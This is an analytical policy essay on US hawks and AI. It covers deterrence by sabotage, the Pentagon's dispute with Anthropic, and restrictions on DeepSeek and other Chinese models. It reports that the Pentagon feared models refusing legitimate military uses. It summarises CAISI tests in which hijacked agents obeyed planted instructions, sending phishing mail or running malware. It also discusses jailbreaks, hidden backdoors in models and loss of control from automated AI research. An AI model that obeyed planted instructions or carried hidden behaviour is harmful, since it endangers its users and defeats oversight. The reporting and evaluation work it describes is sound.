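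"Superintelligence Strategy" warns above all against an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. It describes a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The paper calls loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone tried this at full speed with existing safeguards. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The paper warns that a government afraid of losing to a rival might accept a ten percent or greater risk of losing control of AI.

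*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore rejects the Manhattan Project idea. Satellites would spot the site, many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and Beijing would not stand by while the US built something that could subjugate or destroy it. The paper describes the commission's program as a bid for superintelligence and global dominance. The commission asked only for AGI, but Beijing might well read the program the same way. The paper also rejects a voluntary pause, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody can reliably check compliance.

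The scheme fits awkwardly with other hawkish policies. The Biden administration had sought the largest possible lead over China. Under MAIM, such a lead is dangerous, because a superpower that falls far behind has a strong reason to start sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues still support chip controls, but mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They want chips that report their location and stop working if moved to a forbidden country, features that most hawks want to use against China.

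### Would it work?

The threat of sabotage deters a government only if its rivals can see what it is doing. They can photograph a giant data center, but the chips inside look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or designing the next AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival broke the rules.

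Better security would weaken that reply. A laboratory that met RAND's highest security level would be hard to spy on or quietly sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which on the whole considers deterrence promising, warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hawks who want both perfect security and deterrence by sabotage have to trade one off against the other. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree not to fortify their largest data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. Such an agreement would have to leave laboratories secure enough to keep out criminals but not Chinese or American intelligence agencies.

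A second weakness is the penalty. In the nuclear standoff, a failed attack costs a country its cities. A failed bid for superintelligence might cost only a ruined training run, after which the government could try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies detect 90 percent of secret bids and that saboteurs stop 80 percent of the ones they detect. Then 72 percent of bids fail and 28 percent succeed. If success is worth V and failure costs C, a government gains on average from trying when

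0.28 × V > 0.72 × C

or when success is worth more than about 2.6 times the cost of failure. World dominance could easily be worth that to a government that expected to keep control of its AI. Deterrence would then need nearly perfect detection and sabotage, or a much harsher punishment.

More destructive attacks increase the risk of war, because a government whose power plant has just exploded may not care that the attacker meant only to stop a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to announce the escalation ladder in advance, rely on cyberattacks instead of bombs, and build data centers far from cities. These measures would help, though companies have already built many data centers in crowded places such as Northern Virginia.

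Governments would also have to agree on when sabotage was justified. Laboratories hand over their research to AI gradually, so the start of fully automated research, though a clear threshold in theory, has no exact date. The paper lists defining such thresholds among its "wicked problems," which no technical fix can settle for good. A rival that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting early could mean attacking an ordinary commercial project.

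Even if all this worked, it would only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* considers it implausible that deterrence could stop that progress permanently. The delay would still be an advantage over a race, because each side would slow down as it tried to slow the other.

### Two races

In June 2025, Mark Beall, the former Pentagon AI official, combined the two fears more simply, telling the House Select Committee on the CCP that the United States was in two races. One was a contest with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which America should win. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived."

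Beall's advice on competing with China was hawkish. He wanted to stop Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing American technology, sell American AI to allies, cut regulation and get AI to soldiers in days instead of months or years. On superintelligence, however, he wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing and possibly a treaty, provided each side could verify the other's compliance. He compared this to the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

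A hawk can accept this view without giving up much. It doesn't require anyone to trust China or stop competing with it over drones, factories or office software. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while arming opposite sides in wars.

The same companies are competing in both races, often with the same chips and models. A laboratory that builds a better programming assistant has also built a tool for automating AI research. A treaty on superintelligence would therefore have to restrict something commercially valuable, such as the largest training runs or research without human supervision, and hawks would argue that China was using the treaty to catch up. Aschenbrenner's objection about sudden cheating also applies. Beall's condition of verification answers it only if inspectors can detect a violation before it becomes decisive. He told the committee he hoped this could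 be done but did not explain how.

### Imperfect alignment as an acceptable cost

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the opposite priority in writing on January 9, 2026, in a six-page AI strategy published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. His remark about "imperfect alignment" appears under the heading "Speed Wins," beside an order to measure how quickly units adopt AI.

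The memo doesn't define alignment or mention AGI. It concerns current models, which Hegseth wanted to give to three million military and civilian staff. He probably meant that a model might misunderstand an order or make mistakes, and there is no sign that he was weighing human extinction against delay. But some of his projects leave little room for mistakes. One would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution," which means finding and striking a target.

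Hegseth also changed how the Pentagon handles such mistakes. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and created a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Companies would have to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth worried more about delays in getting AI systems to commanders than about whether commanders trusted them, which had worried the AI commission.

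The case for this is reasonable, since soldiers already fight with imperfect weapons and tired, frightened colleagues, and a model that sometimes errs may still save lives. Arbel and Tokson note that both armies in Ukraine use drones that can choose and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But the argument is strongest when errors are small and someone notices them, and it is weak for a system that hides its aims or one that thousands of units use at once, all with the same fault.

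In a separate passage of the memo, which caused more trouble, Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop all its limits on military use. The company dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

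Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His main objection to surveillance was that AI made possible things that existing law had not anticipated. Only the first reason concerns alignment, even loosely, and neither depends on a belief in superintelligence.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He then gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government shut a supplier out of defense work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security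 and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. He wrote that American soldiers would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

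Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, gave its fuller reasons. He argued that Anthropic could change Claude's weights and safeguards. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad made him doubt that the software would keep working. News reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange.

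Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts split. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The company had no secret access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Its limits existed only in writing, since it could neither see nor stop the military's use of the model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

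A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions. The judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

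Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for saboteurs and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Under the majority's reading, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

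The dispute complicates Hegseth's claim that speed wins. The Pentagon would not accept limits on two uses of a working model, so it ordered its staff to remove the model within 180 days, during what the appeals court called "an active military conflict". In practice, Hegseth put military control of AI ahead of speed, and speed ahead of alignment. He might answer that a supplier's veto would cause longer delays later. That is plausible for a company that could switch its model off, but Lin's findings make it much less plausible for Anthropic.

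Both sides also worried about AI that wouldn't do what its user needed. Anthropic feared that an AI weapon would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that a model would refuse to attack legitimate targets. The Pentagon saw the ethical limits Anthropic had built into Claude as a kind of misalignment. The appeals court counted that training against Anthropic, which is a problem for safety advocates because the same training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

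Hawks were divided over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. The Institute for Progress, which campaigns for chip controls, joined another brief for Anthropic, as did Saif Khan, who worked on those controls in the Biden administration, and Michael Sobolik, a China hawk at the Hudson Institute. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin had overlooked the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses." A hawk who wants the best American AI in the military can reasonably oppose either Anthropic's limits or the loss of Claude.

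### What members of Congress believe

Votes on chips and state AI laws don't show what a member of Congress thinks AGI is, so any count of members' views is rough. Members most often describe AI as a prize to be won. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will "fall behind everywhere." But few members have acted as if they expected a single decisive weapon. A year after the commission proposed its Manhattan Project, Congress had not funded one. In the defense act it passed in December 2025, Congress instead told the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

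A smaller group, probably a few dozen of the 535 members, has publicly treated loss of control as a serious danger. At the hearing where Beall testified, Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was drafting an AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether one country could lose control of an AI and leave the whole world to deal with it. Three months later Josh Hawley, a Republican China hawk, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before companies could release them, partly for signs that people might lose control of them.

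Other members of Congress accept that powerful AI is dangerous but worry about the people who might use it. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have required safety reviews of the most powerful models to address biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, but it did not address AI that escapes control.

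Deterrence by sabotage has little visible support in Congress, perhaps because a member who endorsed it would be inviting China to attack American data centers. Hardly anyone states Hegseth's priority as bluntly as he does, but many come close to it in practice by opposing mandatory testing without saying what they would do about misalignment. Members can hold several of these views at once. Schumer has warned about China, and he also held a private forum for senators on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023.

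The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 seem to have changed few hawks' minds about misalignment. State legislators who had already sponsored safety laws cited the break-ins. The best-known senators behind that autumn's calls for a pause, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, had spent years fighting large corporations, so their support is weak evidence of what hawks think. The Trump administration arranged voluntary security reviews of new models in June, but a hawk can favor such reviews without believing that AI might escape control. A break-in by a disobedient American agent does the same damage as one by a Chinese hacker, and the same test can help prevent both.

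## 2025–2026: restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

On January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. The US government had spent more than two years trying to slow Chinese AI by withholding chips. R1 was one of the best models in the world, and any American could download it, so hawks had to work out what to do about Chinese AI inside the United States.

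### R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained R1 mostly by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, R1 got 79.8 percent right and OpenAI's o1 got 79.2. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

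The figure that alarmed investors came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it built R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on about eight weeks on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek noted that the total excluded its earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Many people still mistook $5.6 million for the full cost of matching OpenAI. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The company lost about $589 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The investors were wrong, and by October Nvidia was worth $5 trillion.

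Opponents of export controls concluded that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and said DeepSeek had complied with the export rules. Hawks instead blamed a gap in the Commerce Department's rules, since DeepSeek had used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that R1 cost about what the normal fall in training costs would predict, and that the next generation of models would need far more chips.

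R1 is inconclusive evidence about whether export controls work, because DeepSeek bought its H800 chips before the Commerce Department restricted their sale to China in October 2023. A fair test would be a model trained entirely on chips that China could get afterward.

### Bans on government use

Agencies acted first, using their ordinary authority over their own computers. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on January 24, and NASA blocked it a week later. On January 31, Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia followed in February.

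Bills in Congress took longer, and most stalled. In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, modeled on the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal phones. In June, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed the broader No Adversarial AI Act. It would require a federal council to list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar agencies from using listed AI without an exemption. In October 2026, Moolenaar still used the phrase "if passed" when describing the act in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

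Congress restricted DeepSeek through the annual defense act in December 2025, after the separate bills had failed to pass. The act orders DeepSeek removed from Pentagon systems, restricts contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, and bars it from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then restricted DeepSeek across most of the remaining federal government. Its order, dated July 24, 2026, relies on a 2018 law that lets the department exclude risky suppliers from federal purchasing. The order became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying and immediately remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. An agency can request an exception within 60 days if it has a "compelling justification," such as harm to a critical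 mission.

Removing DeepSeek's own app is simple, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding its models inside other companies' software is harder. A supplier may have adapted and renamed a model, or bought it from someone who did.

### Limits on private use

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the harshest restriction nine days after R1 came out. His bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Downloading a model would probably have counted as importing it, so a student who tried R1 on a laptop could have committed a crime. The Senate never voted on the bill.

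There is no federal ban on private use. The DHS order does not stop businesses and individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The main exception is for companies working for the Pentagon. In July 2026, Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for broader restrictions on government contractors, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

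In November the White House and the Treasury were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes this as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

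| Measure | Whom it covers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and state bans, from January 2025 | Users of government devices | In force |
| Hawley's bill, January 2025 | Everyone in the United States | Not enacted |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, February 2025 | Federal agencies | Not enacted |
| No Adversarial AI Act, June 2025 | Federal agencies, for AI from four countries | Not enacted |
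| Defense act, December 2025 | Pentagon, its contractors, intelligence agencies | In force |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | In force |
| Disclosure plan, November 2026 | Private companies | Under discussion |

The measures in force mostly name DeepSeek, although it is no longer the only important Chinese developer. A civilian agency barred from using DeepSeek can still use Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen without violating the DHS order.

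### The Select Committee's evidence

In April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi of the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which makes four accusations. It states as fact that DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company, and that DeepSeek slants its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. It says it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek unlawfully distilled American models, and it says DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that are now restricted.

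The last accusation concerns chips that are restricted now, but these may have been legal when DeepSeek bought them, as the H800s were. The finding gave the committee a reason to investigate Nvidia's sales, which it did, but didn't prove smuggling.

The data finding is stronger, since DeepSeek's own privacy policy said it stored users' information in China. But the finding applies to the app and DeepSeek's online service, not to a copy of the model on an American computer.

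The committee also reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85 percent of its responses, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That figure is plausible only for questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, since DeepSeek would have few customers if it dodged that many routine questions.

### The federal evaluation

In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing office, CAISI, compared three versions of DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 sets of tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own machines. The results therefore describe the models, not DeepSeek's service.

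One group of CAISI's tests measured how easily AI agents could be hijacked. If an agent handles someone's email, a stranger can send a message with a hidden instruction, such as an order to forward the user's passwords. CAISI planted such instructions in simulated workplaces. Agents running on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

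In a jailbreak, a user words a forbidden request to get past the model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI tested the models for censorship with 190 politically sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American models did. CAISI ran the weights itself, so some of the slant comes from the models rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

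These numbers are useful to a company choosing a model to read its email, but they are weaker evidence about Chinese intentions. A rushed developer can produce a model that is easy to hijack without wanting to harm anyone, and a model with a deliberately planted flaw might pass all of these tests. Lutnick used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates," which is a reason to read CAISI's numbers separately from the press release.

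Some of the findings also soon became outdated. In 2025 an American model, GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By spring 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. In July it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But the model helped whenever testers asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

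Censorship varies too. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Buyers should therefore check each model for censorship and for vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks, but these problems alone don't support a ban on Chinese models as a class.

### Distillation

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A company that owns the stronger model, the teacher, can see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which gives the weaker model, the student, more to learn from. A rival sees only the words the teacher produced, so it needs a great many of them and wants the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions.

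Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using Claude anyway, through resellers that spread the companies' requests over thousands of fake accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, the reseller opened another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, for a total of more than 16 million.

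DeepSeek's requests show that a rival can get more than answers from a model. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished response. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could use the grades as rewards in its own training. It also asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach a model to avoid those topics. MiniMax adapted fastest. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to it.

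Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and other records, and that it traced DeepSeek's to particular researchers. It has not published those records. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek's employees to the House Select Committee the same month, according to Just Security.

It is harder to say how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but a small number of examples can matter in the last stages of training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason like R1, so 150,000 good ones from Claude would be a substantial addition. They could not have replaced the rest of the training, which for V3 included 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

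Anthropic argued that people were wrong to take Chinese progress as proof that export controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and hasn't measured how much of their progress depended on American models.

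The accusation of theft annoyed people who remembered how American companies had obtained their own training data. Months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had downloaded. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over which practices count as theft and which are standard in the industry. Using fake accounts clearly breaches Anthropic's terms of service, but an American company would struggle to enforce that contract in China. Copyright may not help either, since American law generally protects only work created by people.

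The government has so far mostly issued warnings. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale." In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies guilty of theft by distillation could face sanctions. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and say Beijing was probably aware of it.

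The agencies counted "billions of tokens." Even a hundred billion would be less than 1 percent of V3's training text, so "core" must refer to the value of the copied material rather than its volume. By mid-November the government had not punished any Chinese AI company for distillation.

### Do bans make sense for a model that runs in America?

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. It told Reuters that it uses a few Chinese open models, runs them only through American providers, and keeps the data separate. Running a model's weights on an American server sends no data to China unless other software on the server does.

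This is a good answer to most of DHS's order, because the department's concerns about user accounts, prompts and Chinese servers all involve DeepSeek's own service. Only one of its stated risks applies to a local copy, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," and DHS presents it only as a possibility. That caution places little burden on a federal agency, which can buy another model. The same reasoning would be a weak basis for telling a private company to rebuild its products.

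Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, made a broader case on November 20, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Congress heard a warning about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and the government eventually created a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that Chinese models are worse because anyone can rename them and build them into other products, and users inherit the choices of whoever trained them.

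The comparison with Huawei is partly right. Tracing a renamed model is harder than finding a radio on a cell tower. But Huawei's customers depended on it for parts and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer disappears. The company would depend on the developer if it wanted the next version. The committees report that new Chinese licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

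Hidden behavior is the more serious worry. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code only for certain customers, and ordinary testing might never reveal it. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done this, though the committees' report has a classified annex that outsiders can't assess. Open weights also let users change how a model behaves. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that Beijing censors and released the result for anyone to use.

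A ban on private use would also be difficult because, as the committees concede, no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. Their first recommendation is to build one. Cotton asked for the same in July, and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

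Those measures would do more than a ban for American influence abroad. A company in Jakarta or Nairobi doesn't have to follow American law, and it will probably use a Chinese model if that is the best cheap one. A ban could even backfire by leading other governments to ask the same questions about American AI. Their concern would be reasonable, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline worldwide, which no government can do to a model that users have already downloaded. Bans limited to government computers are less likely to backfire in this way. South Korea, an American ally, imposed one in February 2025.

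### Where safety advocates stand

DeepSeek's R1 worried safety advocates for reasons that had little to do with the Chinese Communist Party. Yoshua Bengio said a closer race was usually bad for safety. Amodei said R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether a model would give out dangerous information about biological weapons, though he didn't think the model was dangerous yet.

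They agree with hawks most on distillation. A student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its refusals, so a model that a laboratory spent months making safe may still be used to create an unsafe copy. Stopping distillation serves both camps and places little burden on American developers.

Bans on government use do much less for safety. They keep a Chinese model away from civil servants, who were unlikely to build weapons with it, but leave it available to criminals. In July 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 21 on CAISI's test of turning software flaws into working attacks, well behind the 57 scored by Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release generally. By September, according to the two House committees, an American developer had found Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building such attacks autonomously. Anyone can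 download that model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to strip of its safeguards. The alliance between hawks and safety advocates is weakest here, because hawks want to counter cheap Chinese models with cheap American ones, while many safety advocates would rather nobody released the weights of a model from any country that can break into banks. If Beijing does restrict foreign access to its best models, hawks will point to the danger of having depended on them, and some safety advocates will be relieved.

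## July 2025: the race with China in the US AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, with "Winning the Race" on the cover. The plan covers topics from power lines to chip smuggling. It gives the race as the reason for most of its measures, including ones that hawks, AI companies and safety advocates had each requested for their own reasons.

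President Trump had ordered the plan on January 23, three days after he returned to office. According to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to work out how. He also told them to undo anything left over from President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that conflicted with that policy. The order does not mention China. The government received 10,068 usable public comments by the March 15 deadline, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, a page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research.

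Three officials signed the finished plan. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had long wanted to restrict some exports and promote others. David Sacks, a technology investor, advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency. Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, had been one of the Senate's leading China hawks. The plan grouped its proposals under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

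### The opening claim

The AI Action Plan says on its first page that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. It offers no evidence for this, though it is a reasonable guess. A customer who builds on one supplier's chips and software finds it expensive to switch, as small American phone companies discovered when they had to remove Huawei's equipment.

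The signers then compared AI to the space race, which fits their claim about ecosystems badly. The United States won the space race by reaching the Moon first, whereas the size of an ecosystem depends on how many people use its products. Someone racing for a decisive new ability will want to withhold chips from the other side, while someone who wants the largest ecosystem will want to sell as many as possible, perhaps even to China. The White House chose to sell chips to allies and withhold them from adversaries, though the plan's passages on chip controls never name China.

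### Fewer rules and faster permits

The AI Action Plan said American companies could stay ahead only if the government removed "red tape." It called for agencies to look for federal rules to repeal and for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against AI companies. Agencies that fund AI were to consider each state's AI laws and limit funding where those laws might make the funding less effective.

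Three weeks before the plan's release, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of expert comments on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the administration was now seeking a similar effect through federal money. He expected the pressure on states to depend on how broadly officials defined "AI-related" funding. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not define "prudent" either.

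This part came mostly from industry. OpenAI (2025) had counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that China would benefit from them, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed exempting companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government from state rules on the security of advanced models. The White House could not grant this exemption itself because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it would take an act of Congress.

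The White House justified faster permits for data centers by contrasting China's rapidly growing electricity grid with American capacity that had "stagnated since the 1970s." American generating capacity has more than doubled since then, although electricity production barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s. Its proposals included exempting data centers from some environmental reviews and opening federal land to them. Anthropic (2025) had also asked for faster permits, as well as a target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, which the White House did not adopt. Anthropic expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts by then.

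### Selling American AI abroad

The White House proposed that groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, software and applications. It called failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would lead allies to turn to China. The proposal was nearly the opposite of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which had capped chip sales to most countries. Trump's officials had abandoned that rule in May. OpenAI had suggested a compromise that would keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move many more countries into the top tier and drop the caps.

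Hawks could support exports to allies as readily as chip companies could. In November, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025) told the Commerce Department that promoting AI exports was a chance for the United States to "cement its lead over China." Soon afterward, one of its analysts appeared before Congress and attacked sales to China. Chilukuri was more worried about the tone. He wrote that foreign governments already fear depending on American cloud companies, and that a policy of "dominance" is a poor way to win them over.

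The export drive also included open-weight models. The White House hoped American ones would become global standards and left developers to decide whether to release them. Caleb Withers of CNAS agreed that catching up with Chinese open models should be the priority. Safety advocates who would rather keep dangerous weights private got only a promise to test models for risks.

### Chip controls and location checks

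Hawks and safety advocates had both wanted better enforcement of the chip controls, and the White House proposed several measures:

- Location checks: officials would explore, with industry, whether advanced chips could prove that they were not in a forbidden country.
- Smuggling: intelligence officers would help the Commerce Department find the countries through which chips were leaking.
- Chipmaking parts: new controls would cover components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules covered the main machines but many of their parts were free to sell.
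- Allies: countries that filled orders American companies had to refuse could face tariffs, or US controls on foreign goods made with American technology.

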